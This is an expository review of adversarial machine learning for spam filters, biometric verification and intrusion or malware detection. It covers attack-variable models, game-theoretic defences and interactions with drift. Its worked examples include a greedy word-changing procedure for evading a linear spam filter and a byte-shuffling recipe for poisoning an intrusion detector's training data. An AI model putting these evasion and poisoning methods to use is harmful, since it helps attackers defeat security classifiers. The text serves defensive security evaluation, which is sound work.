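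The share of impostors a system accepts depends on how often manipulations occur together, as well as on how common each one is. Suppose 10% of impostors fake a fingerprint and 10% fake a face. Suppose also that the system accepts 20% of impostors with one fake trait, 90% of those with two and, for simplicity, none of the others. If the two choices are independent, 18% of impostors fake exactly one trait and 1% fake both, so the system accepts 0.18 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.9, or 4.5%, of all impostors. If the same 10% fake both, the system accepts 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. Each new variable also doubles the number of combinations, so ten kinds of manipulation give 1,024 groups.

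### Added attacks and converted samples

An earlier version of the model appears in Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2011), in *Design of robust classifiers for adversarial environments*, which uses a different order of factors:

p(X,Y,A) = p(A) p(Y|A) p(X|Y,A).

This is also a complete chain-rule factorization, so the two versions cover the same joint distributions. When varying the strength of the attack, a designer who starts with p(A) is likely to keep the mix of classes among unmanipulated samples fixed and add attack samples, while one who starts with p(Y) is likely to keep the class prior fixed and convert existing malicious samples into attack samples.

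In a hypothetical stream, 60% of messages are spam. When the stream is under attack, attack samples make up 20% of it, and all of them are spam.

| Per 1,000 messages | No attack | Attacks added | Spam converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 400 | 320 | 400 |
| Unmanipulated spam | 600 | 480 | 400 |
| Attack samples | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of spam in the stream | 60% | 68% | 60% |
| Share of attack samples within spam | 0% | 29% | 33% |

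In the middle column, new spammers have joined, and 250 attack messages have arrived for every 1,000 of the old kind. In the last column, the existing spammers have rewritten a third of their messages. Either factorization can express both cases. The 2014 version produces the middle column with p(M) = 0.68 and p(A=1|M) = 0.29. A designer who changes the attack share p(A=1|M) but leaves the prior p(M) unchanged will simulate existing spammers rewriting their messages, even when the threat is additional traffic.

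Biggio's lecture slides explain p(A=1) as a share of the malicious samples, but in the formula it is a share of all samples. In the middle column, the first share is 29% and the second is 20%. The two are equal only if the attack share is the same in both classes, or if all samples are malicious.

### A likelihood-ratio rule that expects attacks

The 2011 paper aimed to build classifiers as well as test them. Biggio and colleagues used their model of the data to design generative classifiers, which estimate p(X|Y) for each class and use it to classify each sample. They evaluated the method on biometric verification and spam filtering. The 2014 paper calls the results encouraging but preliminary.

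A likelihood-ratio rule blocks a message if p(x|M)/p(x|L) exceeds a threshold t. To prepare the rule for attacks, the designer replaces p(x|M) with the mixture

(1 − a) p_D(x|M) + a u(x),

where u is an assumed attack distribution. A designer who doesn't know what the attacks will look like can make u uniform, so that every possible feature vector is equally likely. The table applies this to the January figures for the filter with two words, where half the mail is spam. There are four word patterns, so u(x) is 0.25 for each, and a is 0.4.

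| Words in the message | p(x\|L) | p_D(x\|M) | Mixture for M | Ratio without u | Ratio with u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.292 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| "free" only | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.460 | 10 | 7.7 |
| "meeting" only | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.136 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.112 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

With a threshold of 1, the ordinary rule blocks only messages that contain "free" but not "meeting". The new rule also blocks messages that contain both words, a combination that was rare in both classes and that a spammer produces by adding "meeting" to an advertisement.

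Without an attack, the new rule catches slightly more spam than the ordinary rule, but it blocks 10% of legitimate mail instead of 6%, and the error rises from 0.23 to 0.24. Now suppose attackers control 40% of the spam and add "meeting" to any of those messages that lack it. The ordinary rule then detects only 36% of all spam and its error rises to 0.35, while the new rule detects 62% and its error stays at 0.24. The designer does not need an accurate guess of a here, since any value from 9% to 100% leads to the same rule. But a spammer who learns of the change can misspell "free" instead, and both rules will let that message through.

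The uniform distribution helps because it keeps the probability of every pattern in the malicious class at or above a × u(x). A pattern then has to be reasonably common in legitimate mail to pass. The rule treats unfamiliar patterns the same way whether they come from attackers or from a new topic in legitimate mail, so it protects against attacks but makes more errors under benign drift.

In high dimensions, the probability floor set by the uniform distribution u is too low to matter. Suppose a filter uses 1,000 words, each occurring independently in 10% of legitimate messages. A typical legitimate message then has a probability of about 2^−469, whereas u gives every vector 2^−1000. A message drawn from u would contain about half the vocabulary, which no spammer would send. The uniform distribution works better with a handful of features, such as the two similarity scores of a biometric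 system.

### Degrees of manipulation

A yes-or-no attack variable doesn't distinguish a crude rubber finger from an excellent copy. The attack distribution can in principle cover both, but a designer who has no fake samples has to assume something about how good the fakes will be. Biometrics researchers commonly assumed that a fake trait produces the same distribution of similarity scores as the genuine one.

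Akhtar (2012), in *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, compared this worst case with a large set of real spoof attacks, including ones that used silicone and latex fingerprints and photographs of faces. The worst case did not represent the real attacks in general. How well it fitted them depended on the trait, the matching algorithm and how the attacker made the fake, so Akhtar summarized these factors in a single parameter called attack strength.

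Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, turned the strength into a random quantity. They simulate the score of a fake as

S_fake = α S_genuine + (1 − α) S_impostor,

where S_genuine and S_impostor are scores drawn independently from genuine users and from impostors without a fake. The strength α comes from a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1, with a mean and a spread that the designer chooses. If α is always 1 the fake is perfect, and if it is always 0 the fake achieves nothing.

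This differs from a mixture, which would give each fake either a genuine score or an impostor's score. Take a genuine score of 0.8, an impostor score of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.7. In a half-and-half mixture, half the fakes pass. With α fixed at 0.5, every fake scores 0.5 and fails. If α is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a fake passes when α exceeds 0.83, which happens 17% of the time. The mean score is 0.5 in all three cases, so it is not enough to predict how many fakes will pass.

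In the data Biggio and colleagues examined for the 2016 paper, the scores of fakes always lay between those of impostors and genuine users. Fake fingerprints mostly scored like ordinary impostors but had a long tail of high scores, whereas fake faces had no such tail. Varying the mean and spread of α gives the designer a range of possible false acceptance rates for fakes that nobody has made yet. The model can't represent a fake that scores higher than genuine samples, such as one an attacker has optimized against the matching algorithm.

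The accuracy of the assumption about how good the fakes are affects the system's design as well as its testing. A rule for combining face and fingerprint scores that is designed for perfect fakes will give too little weight to good scores and reject more genuine users.

### Reasoning back to the original sample

Later models treat the manipulation as a hidden event and let it depend on the original sample. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, have the filter consider every original message x that an attacker could have turned into the message x' that arrived. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the filter blocks x' when

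p(M) × the sum over x of p(x→x'|x,M) p_D(x|M) > p(L) p_D(x'|L),

where p(x→x'|x,M) is the probability that a spammer with message x sends x'. Leaving the message alone counts as one of his options.

The earlier example was a message with both "free" and "meeting". Suppose the filter is designed on the assumption that spammers add "meeting" to half of the messages that contain only "free" and leave all others alone. The sum for spam is then 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.32, against 0.04 for legitimate mail, so the filter blocks the message. It can also infer A. The probability that someone manipulated this message is 0.30/(0.32 + 0.04), or 83%. If the assumption were that spammers alter only 5% of such messages, that probability would be 33%, so the inference is only as reliable as the assumption about spammers' behaviour.

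To estimate this behaviour, Naveiro and colleagues simulate the spammer's decision. He gains if the filter lets his message through and loses something for each word he adds. The designer does not know his exact gains, losses or beliefs about the filter, so the method draws them at random many times and finds his best choice each time. The fraction of draws in which he would turn x into x' is the estimate of p(x→x'|x,M).

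They tested the method on 4,601 e-mails, 1,813 of them spam, with 54 words as features and a simulated spammer who could add at most one word. Its accuracy on the attacked mail was above 90%, higher than an ordinary naive Bayes filter achieved on the same mail before the attack. The spammer's penalty for adding a word was a tenth of his gain from getting a message through, so he nearly always added one. This made unaltered spam rare, so the filter could let through legitimate messages that resembled it.

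The spammer's gains and costs in this test also matched the averages assumed in the filter's model. In further tests, Naveiro and colleagues made the spammer's beliefs about the filter differ from those in the model, and accuracy stayed above 87%. None of these tests included a kind of attack that the filter was not designed to handle.

The sum over originals takes more computation when the attacker has more freedom. With 54 words and one insertion, at most 55 originals can lead to a given message. If the attacker may change any number of words, 2^54 originals can. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach*, sample originals instead of listing them. Their method draws a clean sample, simulates what an attacker would do with it, and keeps it only if the result matches or closely resembles the sample that arrived. It then averages the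 classifier's predictions for the retained originals to choose the label. This works with classifiers that model only p(Y|X), and with more than two classes.

One of their examples shows the need for such a defence. An unprotected classifier sorted programs into three kinds of malware and a benign class using 76 yes-or-no features. Its accuracy fell from 69% on clean data to 53% when the attacker could change one feature and 42% when he could change four, so a single change caused more than half of the drop.

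In *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020) build a neural network that learns the hidden variable from data, representing manipulations separately from the other hidden causes of an input. The network was more robust to unseen manipulations than networks trained only to predict the label. However, such a variable describes what happened to the input, not whether anyone meant to mislead a classifier.

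The factorizations with A leave out the deployed classifier, although an attacker's best manipulation depends on it. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, include the classifier by writing the manipulation as a random channel p(x'|x,θ), where θ are the classifier's parameters. The channel can mix several attack methods. In the version that protects a classifier during operation, the label depends only on the original x, since spam remains spam after a change of spelling. The classifier then averages its predictions over the possible originals. A simple implementation has to keep the whole training set and calculate the probability of each manipulation, but this probability can't be calculated for many realistic attacks.

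A second version therefore accounts for attacks during training instead, by having the model learn from simulated manipulations of each training sample. Adversarial training, the standard defence that trains a classifier on the worst manipulation found for each sample, is the limiting case with a single certain attack and a single estimate of θ. Because the channel depends on θ, retraining the classifier also changes the attack distribution. A designer who reuses attack samples made for the old classifier may therefore be testing the new one against an attack that nobody would choose.

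## From an attacker's goal to simulated attack data

If nobody has attacked a classifier yet, its designer has no attack samples from which to estimate p(A|Y) or p(X|Y,A=1). In 2014, Biggio and colleagues proposed deriving both from a description of the attacker. The designer specifies what the attacker wants, what he knows about the classifier and which data he can change, then works out what a rational attacker would do. This what-if analysis estimates how much damage such an attacker would do, but not how likely an attack is.

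### Goal, knowledge and capability

Attackers' goals differ in the type of violation they aim for. In an integrity violation, malicious samples pass as legitimate. In an availability violation, legitimate users lose access, for instance because a filter has learned to block their mail. In a privacy violation, the attacker extracts confidential information, such as a stored biometric template. Goals also differ in how specific they are. A spammer rarely cares which messages get through, while an impostor wants the system to identify him as a particular person.

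The attacker's knowledge may include the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained classifier's parameters, and the labels it gives to samples he submits. His capability depends on whether he can influence the training data or only later inputs, whether he can change the class prior, how many samples of each class he controls, and which features he can change and by how much.

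The designer uses these assumptions to derive the class prior, the share of attack samples in each class, and the manipulation function φ. The table shows how Biggio and colleagues did this for their three applications.

| | Spam filtering | Biometric verification | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get as much spam through as possible | Pass as a particular user | Get later intrusions through |
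| Knowledge | Features, weights and threshold | The user's identity and the traits in use | Features and type of classifier |
| Capability | Change up to n_max words in each spam message | Fake one of two traits | Add packets to the training data, up to half of the total |
| Class prior | As in D | As in D | p_tr(M) = share of added packets |
| Attack share p(A=1\|M) | 1 in the test data | 1 in the test data | 1 in the training data, 0 in the test data |
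| Attack samples | Spam with the lowest score within the limit | Impostor scores with one genuine score put in | Copies of the intrusions' feature vectors |

Legitimate samples stay unchanged in all three cases. The results describe complete attacks, so the designer has to scale them down for a partial one.

### The manipulation function for a linear filter

A linear filter calculates a score

g(x) = w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n + w_0

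and blocks a message if the score is zero or higher. The spammer can add a word, which turns its feature from 0 to 1, or disguise one, which turns it from 1 to 0. If he may change at most n_max words, his best attack is

φ(x) = the x' with the lowest g(x') among all vectors that differ from x in at most n_max features.

Each change moves the score by the weight of that word, whatever else the message contains. The spammer can therefore find the best attack without trying all combinations:

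1. Sort the words by the absolute value of their weights, largest first.
2. Take the next word. If its weight is positive and the message contains it, disguise it. If its weight is negative and the message lacks it, add it. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. Repeat step 2 until n_max words have changed or the list ends.

Suppose a filter checks five words, with invented weights of +2.0 for "free", −1.8 for "meeting", +1.5 for "winner", +0.8 for "offer" and −0.5 for "christmas", and w_0 = −0.2. The next table shows the procedure applied to three spam messages with a limit of two changes.

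| Words in the message | Score, no change | After one change | After two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "free", "winner", "offer" | 4.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| "free", "winner", "offer", "meeting" | 2.3 | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| "free", "christmas" | 1.3 | −0.7 | −2.5 |

The spammer first disguises "free" in all three messages. He then adds "meeting" to the first and third. The second already contains that word, so he disguises "winner" instead. If spam consisted of these three messages in equal numbers, the filter would detect all of it without an attack, two thirds after one change and one third after two. A third change would get the first message through as well.

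The strength of this attack depends on what the spammer knows. If he knew which words count for and against him but not how much, he might pick two of the five possible changes to the first message at random. That would lower the score by 2.64 on average, compared with 3.8 for the best two. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek objected that earlier work unrealistically assumed perfect knowledge of the classifier, and they studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer a classifier instead. Perfect knowledge is still a useful worst case for a security test, since a spammer who knows less can't do better within the same limit.

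### Spam filters with equal accuracy

Biggio and colleagues applied this φ to real mail from the TREC 2007 corpus, manipulating the spam in the test set of 10,000 later messages. They compared two linear classifiers that were standard at the time, a support vector machine and logistic regression, each with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words.

The performance measure was the area under part of the ROC curve, which plots the share of spam that a filter catches against the share of legitimate mail that it blocks, for every possible threshold. The area includes only the part of the curve where the filter blocks at most a tenth of legitimate mail, because a filter that blocks more is useless in practice. A perfect filter scores 0.1 and random guessing scores 0.005.

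Without an attack, all eight filters performed about equally well, so the usual evaluation gave no reason to prefer any of them. As n_max increased, their scores fell at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did clearly better than the other seven at every strength of attack. The partial area had fallen to zero by 30 to 50 changed words, depending on the filter, which means that the filter caught no spam even with a threshold that blocked a tenth of legitimate mail.

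One plausible reason for the differences is how a filter spreads its weights across words. If a message's score of 4 comes from two words with a weight of 2 each, an attacker can remove it by disguising those two words. The attacker would have to disguise forty words if the same score came from words with a weight of 0.1 each. Two such filters can be equally accurate on mail that nobody has manipulated.

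The simulation changed feature vectors, not actual e-mails. A spammer can easily append fifty words to a message, but disguising fifty words may make the message useless as an advertisement. The limit n_max treats both kinds of change as equally difficult, so a real spammer might have needed more or fewer changes than the simulated one to defeat these filters.

### Perfect copies of a face or a fingerprint

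The biometric experiment tested the common belief that an impostor has to fake every trait to get past a system that checks several. Biggio and colleagues used face and fingerprint similarity scores from 517 people, with one genuine attempt per person and 516 impostor attempts by the others. This gave 517 genuine pairs of scores and 266,772 impostor pairs. They trained the system on a random 80% and tested it on the rest.

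The system accepted a claim if the likelihood ratio p(x|L)/p(x|M) was high enough. It treated the face and fingerprint scores as independent within each class, so this ratio was the product of one ratio for each score. The simulation of a perfect fake replaced one of the impostor's two scores with a genuine user's score.

They considered a threshold at which the system accepted 90% of genuine attempts.

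| Impostor presents | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| His own face and fingerprint | 0.001 |
| A perfect fake face and his own fingerprint | 0.10 |
| His own face and a perfect fake fingerprint | About 0.70 |

Because the system multiplies the factors from each trait, faking one trait can be enough. Suppose the threshold is 100, a genuine-looking fingerprint contributes a factor of 20,000 and a stranger's face a factor of 1/50. An impostor with a fake fingerprint then scores 400, and the system accepts him even though his face plainly doesn't match. If he fakes his face instead, and a genuine-looking face contributes only 300 and a stranger's fingerprint 1/30, he scores 10 and the system rejects him. An impostor gains more by faking a trait that is more reliable in ordinary use, because the system gives that trait more weight.

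The false acceptance rate of 0.70 applies only to impostors who have a perfect fake fingerprint. If 1% of impostors had one, the overall rate would be 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.70, or about 0.008, which is still eight times the rate for which the designer set the threshold. The 0.70 is also less precise than one would expect from the number of impostor pairs. The fake scores came from the test set's genuine users, and there were only about 103 of them, so the sampling error is several percentage points.

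### Poisoned traffic

The third experiment simulated a poisoning attack on an intrusion detector. The detector was a one-class support vector machine, which learns from normal traffic alone. It compares each new packet with the training packets, using the similarity

exp(−γ × squared distance between the two packets' byte frequencies),

and raises an alarm if the packet is not similar enough to the training data as a whole. The parameter γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. At a squared distance of 2, it is 0.37 for γ = 0.5 but 0.98 for γ = 0.01.

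Biggio and colleagues trained the detector on the first 20,000 packets a web server received one day, and tested it on the first 20,000 from the next day plus 205 malicious packets from known intrusions. The attack packets added to the training data had exactly the same byte frequencies as these intrusions. An attacker can produce such a packet by shuffling the bytes of a real intrusion, which preserves the byte frequencies. Shuffling also makes the packet harmless, so the operator has no reason to remove it from the training data.

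Without an attack, γ = 0.5 gave slightly better results than γ = 0.01. When attack packets made up about 1% of the training data (about 200 beside 20,000 normal packets), γ = 0.5 was already worse, and its performance kept dropping as their share grew. With γ = 0.01, performance stayed almost the same until the share exceeded 30% (about 8,600 attack packets), and then declined only very slightly.

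When γ is large, the detector forms a small peak of normality around each training packet, so a few hundred injected packets create peaks exactly where the later intrusions will fall. When γ is small, every training packet affects the detector's output almost everywhere, and the 20,000 normal packets outweigh the injected ones. A designer who looked only at performance without an attack would have chosen the large, vulnerable γ for a small gain in accuracy.

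### Drift in the no-attack baseline

In the spam and traffic experiments, the test data were more recent than the training data, so the results without a simulated attack already include any benign drift that occurred in between. The biometric data were split at random, so ageing does not affect the baseline for that experiment.

The drift was probably small in both experiments. The traffic experiment compares two consecutive days. The spam experiment used roughly the first quarter of the TREC 2007 corpus, which covers about three months. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) used the same corpus in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* and believed that its earlier and later messages followed nearly identical distributions. The baselines are therefore weak evidence of how these classifiers would have performed after a year, with or without an attack.

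The spam baseline also contains real attacks. Spammers in 2007 were already disguising words to get past filters, and some of their messages are in the corpus. A=0 therefore means only that the simulated attacker has not modified a message.

### Deriving the attack from a game

The limit n_max and the attack share of 1 are assumptions that the designer has to supply. Game theory offers a way to derive the extent of the attack from the attacker's costs and benefits. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game between two players:

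- The spammer chooses φ to maximize the expected value of his gain from messages that get through, minus the cost of changing x into φ(x).
- The filter's designer chooses f to maximize the expected value of the labels that f assigns to φ(x), minus the cost of measuring the features.

In the five-word example, suppose a message that gets through is worth 2.5 to the spammer and each changed word costs him 1. The message with "free" and "christmas" needs one change and the one with "free", "winner", "offer" and "meeting" needs two, so he alters both. The remaining message needs three changes, which would cost more than it is worth, so he sends it unaltered and the filter blocks it. The costs now determine the attack share, which is two thirds.

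This spammer also stops as soon as his message passes, while the one in the 2014 experiment always used his full allowance. For the message with "free" and "christmas", he stops at a score of −0.7 instead of going on to −2.5. If the designer made the filter stricter by one point, it would catch the message at −0.7 but not at −2.5. A test with cost-minimizing attacks can therefore make a small threshold adjustment look more effective than it would be against a spammer who leaves himself a margin.

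Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only his own. At an equilibrium, attack samples would not become outdated when the designer retrains, because the equilibrium φ is already a best response to the equilibrium filter. But finding an equilibrium is generally infeasible. Five yes-or-no features give 32 possible messages and 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, ways for a filter to label them, and each additional feature squares that number.

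Dalvi and colleagues therefore calculated one move by each player. The designer trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter, the spammer finds the easiest way to change his messages so that they get past it, and the designer builds a new filter that accounts for exactly those changes. They assumed that each player knows exactly what the other stands to gain and lose, that the spammer thinks he is facing the ordinary filter, that the designer expects him to respond optimally, and that the training data are clean.

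They tested the method on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer gained 20 for each message that got through. He could add words in one version and replace words with synonyms in another, and he lost 1 for each word added or replaced. The table gives the results when the designer's penalty for blocking a legitimate message was ten times the penalty for missing a spam message.

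| | Spam missed, of 481 | Legitimate mail blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no attack | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| New filter, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| New filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The new filter completely undid the attack when the spammer added words. However, it was tested only against the spammer it was designed for, who was still trying to get past the old filter. When both sides continued to respond in turn, the filter's performance kept alternating between two values.

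### An equilibrium and its assumptions

Brückner and colleagues changed the game so that they could calculate an equilibrium. Both players move at the same time, and the messages are points in a continuous space, so the sender can shift each one by any amount. With x_i for an original message and x'_i for the changed version, the costs that the players minimize are

designer: average loss on the changed messages + (ρ_D/2) × ‖w‖²

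sender: average loss if every message should count as legitimate + (ρ_S/2) × average of ‖x'_i − x_i‖².

The second term in the designer's cost discourages large weights, and the second term in the sender's cost discourages large changes. The sender represents all senders, including honest ones, and wants every message to pass. His interests therefore conflict with the designer's over spam but agree over legitimate mail. Brückner and colleagues considered a worst-case analysis too pessimistic for spammers because it assumes that the opponent wants to do as much harm as possible, whereas spammers want to make money.

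According to the paper, playing the equilibrium is rational only if both players move simultaneously, know each other's cost functions and options, and act rationally, and if there is exactly one equilibrium. If there are several and each player aims for a different one, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad for either. For a version of logistic regression with equal weight on all messages, the paper proves that there is only one equilibrium if ρ_D × ρ_S is at least 1. This guarantee requires the combined penalties on changing messages and on large model weights to be strong enough, much as retraining in performative prediction converges only if the data do not respond too strongly. In experiments, the algorithms still found a single equilibrium when the product was as low as a quarter of this threshold. Below that, some runs failed to converge or began to approach different equilibria.

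On mail from an e-mail provider, ordinary logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.957 when nobody changed the data and 0.912 when the sender played his equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium filter scored 0.924 and 0.925 under the same conditions. It was about three points worse without an attack and about one point better under attack, so on these figures it would be the better choice only if attacks were common.

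Brückner and colleagues then tested the filters on real mail that arrived after the training period, using four collections, each divided into 20 successive parts. The equilibrium version of the support vector machine did significantly better than the ordinary one in 65 of the 80 parts and significantly worse in 2. The advantage was slight on TREC 2007, which fits their view that this corpus hardly drifts. The result is good evidence that the method suits changing mail, but weaker evidence that spammers play an equilibrium, because later mail also differs through benign drift. A filter trained to withstand shifted messages may cope better with both benign and adversarial change.

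In the game, the designer must still guess how far an attacker will go, now by setting ρ_S, the attacker's penalty for changing a message. Brückner and colleagues could hardly estimate ρ_S from past data. They held back the newest part of the training data to tune it, but its value made almost no difference there, although it mattered for later mail. The assumption that both players move simultaneously is also doubtful if a spammer can test his messages against the filter before sending them. The designer then moves first, and the appropriate model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits and the other responds.

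### Simulated and real attacks

Biometrics researchers can check simulated attacks against real ones by making fake traits. *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) compared the same systems under physical fakes and simulated perfect ones. The tests with physical fakes confirmed that an impostor can defeat a system that checks two traits by faking only one. But assuming perfect fakes could be too pessimistic, which is consistent with Akhtar's comparison. The rates of 0.10 and 0.70 are therefore best read as estimates for a very skilled forger.

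A simulation that misestimates the damage from an attack can still be useful if it ranks the candidate designs correctly. Akhtar used his model of attack strength to rank several rules for combining face and fingerprint scores, and the ranking was correct when he checked it against actual fakes. Choosing between the eight spam filters also depended on ranking them, but nobody checked that ranking against real spammers.

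Simulations underestimate the danger when an attacker does something the designer has not thought of. Image spam is the clearest case. The five-word filter finds none of its words in a message that consists of a picture, so the score is w_0 = −0.2 and the message passes. Getting the message with "free", "winner" and "offer" through by changing words would have taken three changes, and the limit is two. That limit does not apply to the picture, because the spammer's effort goes into making it rather than into altering words. In their chapter on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that simulating attacks in advance does not account for unknown or changing aspects of the adversary, though it can still force him to work harder.

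Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) report in *Pattern recognition systems under attack* that attackers can exploit trivial flaws outside the learning component, such as errors in the software that parses the input before it reaches the classifier. Any φ that operates on feature vectors cannot represent such an attack, because it applies only after parsing.

These experiments, from 2004 to 2014, used classifiers that are small by today's standards, but evaluations of much larger models in 2025 and 2026 found the same problem. Defences that stopped nearly every attack in a fixed collection often failed once attackers knew the defence and could revise their attacks after each failed attempt.

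## Attacks and benign drift on one time axis

The 2014 attack simulations test a classifier at a single moment. A classifier used for years is exposed to both benign drift and attacks, and each can change the effect of the other. Biggio and colleagues sketch this case in one paragraph of their 2014 paper. They let the distribution of unmanipulated data change with time, as p(X,Y,A=0,t), and make the attack distribution at time t a function of that distribution.

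This is a reasonable starting point because attackers work with current material. A spammer disguises this month's advertisement and imitates the legitimate mail people write now. But the paper does not specify the function, how the unmanipulated data change, how quickly the attacker reacts, whether the share of attack samples changes, or what the designer does in the meantime. None of its three experiments uses the extension.

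### A recursion for both kinds of change

With a time index, the factorization with the attack variable becomes

p_t(X,Y,A) = p_t(Y) p_t(A|Y) p_t(X|Y,A).

Each period, say a month, then has four steps:

1. The class prior and the unmanipulated data, p_t(X|Y,A=0), change according to a drift model such as a random walk or a set of recurring regimes.
2. The attacker decides how many malicious samples to manipulate and picks the manipulation function φ_t that serves him best against f_t, as far as he knows it. If he selects samples without regard to content, the attack distribution is the distribution of φ_t(x) for x drawn from p_t(X|M,A=0).
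3. The deployed classifier f_t labels everything that arrives.
4. The designer trains f_{t+1} on what has arrived, with labels from people or from f_t itself.

Step 2 adds the classifier, which the 2014 sketch leaves out. This omission is harmless if the designer trains only on unmanipulated data, because those data then determine f_t. Once attack samples enter the training set, f_t also depends on past attacks, and so does the attacker's next choice. A simulation must then follow the whole history, because this month's clean data no longer determine this month's attack.

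Benign drift can change an attack through retraining alone. The five-word filter from the previous section gives "meeting" a weight of −1.8. A message with "free" and "christmas" scores 1.3, and a spammer who only adds words can get it through by adding "meeting", which lowers the score to −0.5. Suppose the office starts to write "call" instead, and the designer retrains the filter with "call" as a sixth word, which gives "meeting" a weight of −0.4 and "call" a weight of −1.8. Adding "meeting" now lowers the score only to 0.9, so the filter blocks the message, but adding "call" gets it through. The spammer has to change his messages because the designer retrained the filter to match the office's new vocabulary, and "meeting" would still have worked against the old filter.

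An attacker who takes longer to study a filter than the designer takes to replace it always optimizes against an old version. This helps the designer only if the new version differs in the weights that the attack exploits. Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013) describe an arms race in which the designer analyses each new attack and either retrains or adds features. Adding features changes X, so the distributions before and after step 4 cover different sets of measurements.

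Biggio and colleagues noted in 2014 that the two kinds of change need different tests. With ordinary drift, the designer wants to know how quickly a classifier recovers after a change, whereas a security test should find the most relevant attacks before deployment. The recursion can serve both purposes if the designer runs it with and without attacks, and with and without drift.

### Dividing up a loss of detection

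The earlier filter detects 95% of unmanipulated malicious samples and 30% of attack samples, and attackers manipulate 40% of the malicious class. Suppose a year of drift lowers the first rate to 85% and, for now, that it leaves the second unchanged. The four runs give the following detection rates.

| | No attack | 40% manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| No drift | 95% | 69% |
| Drift | 85% | 63% |

The last figure, 63%, is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 30%. Detection has fallen by 32 percentage points, from 95% to 63%. If the designer counts drift first, drift accounts for 10 points (95 to 85) and the attack for 22 (85 to 63). If the designer counts the attack first, it accounts for 26 points (95 to 69) and drift for 6 (69 to 63).

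The split depends on whether drift or the attack is counted first, because some losses have two sufficient causes. Among 1,000 malicious samples, drift alone leads to 100 additional misses. If attackers manipulate 40% of the samples at random, they will manipulate about 40 of those 100. Drift adds no misses among the manipulated samples, because their detection rate is 30% with or without drift. These 40 misses, or 4 percentage points, are therefore assigned to whichever cause the designer counts first. Averaging the two orders gives 8 points for drift and 24 for the attack, but this is only a convention for sharing the overlap.

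To decide what to repair, the designer can compare how much detection would improve if each cause were removed. Undoing the drift would raise detection by 6 points, from 63% to 69%, while stopping the attack would raise it by 22, to 85%. The remaining 4 points return only if both causes are removed. Retraining that corrects the drift but not the attack therefore recovers 6 points, although drift alone would have lowered detection by 10.

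All this depends on how drift affects the attack samples. If the classifier would have detected 40% of them when it was new, drift lowers the results for both groups by 10 points. Drift then accounts for 10 points of the total loss and the attack for 22, regardless of the order. If it would have detected 50%, the top right cell is 77%, and drift causes a loss of 14 points under attack compared with 10 without, so it makes the attack more effective. In operation, only the 63% can be observed, and only with correct labels, so the other cells have to come from simulation.

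### Old classifiers under attack

Drift can help an attacker even if it causes no misses by itself. With the original weights, a message with "free" and "winner" scores 3.3, and a spammer must make two changes to get it past the filter. If spammers drop "winner" for commercial reasons, the score falls to 1.8. The filter still catches the message, so its measured detection rate stays the same, but a spammer can now evade it by disguising only "free".

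*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) looked for such an effect in Android programs from 2008 to 2020. It used 166 static features, such as the permissions a program requests, and 288 dynamic features, which count a running program's calls to the operating system. The data came from real phones and from emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone. Seven kinds of classifier went through three protocols:

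- Same year: train and test on different programs from one year.
- Cross-year: train on one year and test on later years without updates.
- Expanding window: train on all years up to a given one and test on later years.

The main attack changed the features that most increased the error of a logistic regression model trained on the same data. The study then tested the altered samples on the seven classifiers. After rounding to valid values, the attack changed about five features per program.

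Accuracy fell as the gap between training and test years grew, both with and without the attack. For cross-year training, the rank correlation between the gap and the loss of accuracy under attack ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, depending on the features and the device. The next table compares training methods on the real-phone data and includes an extra test that used only the last three years.

| Features | Training data | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
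|---|---|---|---|
| Static | One year, no updates | 0.861 | 0.596 |
| Static | All years so far | 0.874 | 0.615 |
| Static | Last three years | 0.860 | 0.530 |
| Dynamic | One year, no updates | 0.782 | 0.773 |
| Dynamic | All years so far | 0.693 | 0.666 |
| Dynamic | Last three years | 0.688 | 0.675 |

The study's abstract reports that retraining on an expanding window reduces the loss of robustness. In this table, it does so only for static features, and only slightly. With dynamic features, retraining lowered accuracy by 9 points without an attack and by 11 under attack. The paper suggests that old samples can make it harder for a model to adapt to recent ones, but training on only the last three years did no better, so outdated data can't be the whole explanation.

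The study measures lost robustness as the fall in accuracy under attack relative to the same-year test, so the measure includes ordinary drift. For dynamic features without updates, the fall was 0.169, but the table shows that the attack itself lowered accuracy by only 0.009. The classifier would therefore have lost nearly all of this accuracy without an attacker. The evidence that drift makes attacks easier comes mainly from the static features, where accuracy under attack fell more steeply than ordinary accuracy in several settings, especially for classifiers trained on the oldest programs. The paper proposes that drift moves samples closer to the decision boundary, as in the example with "winner".

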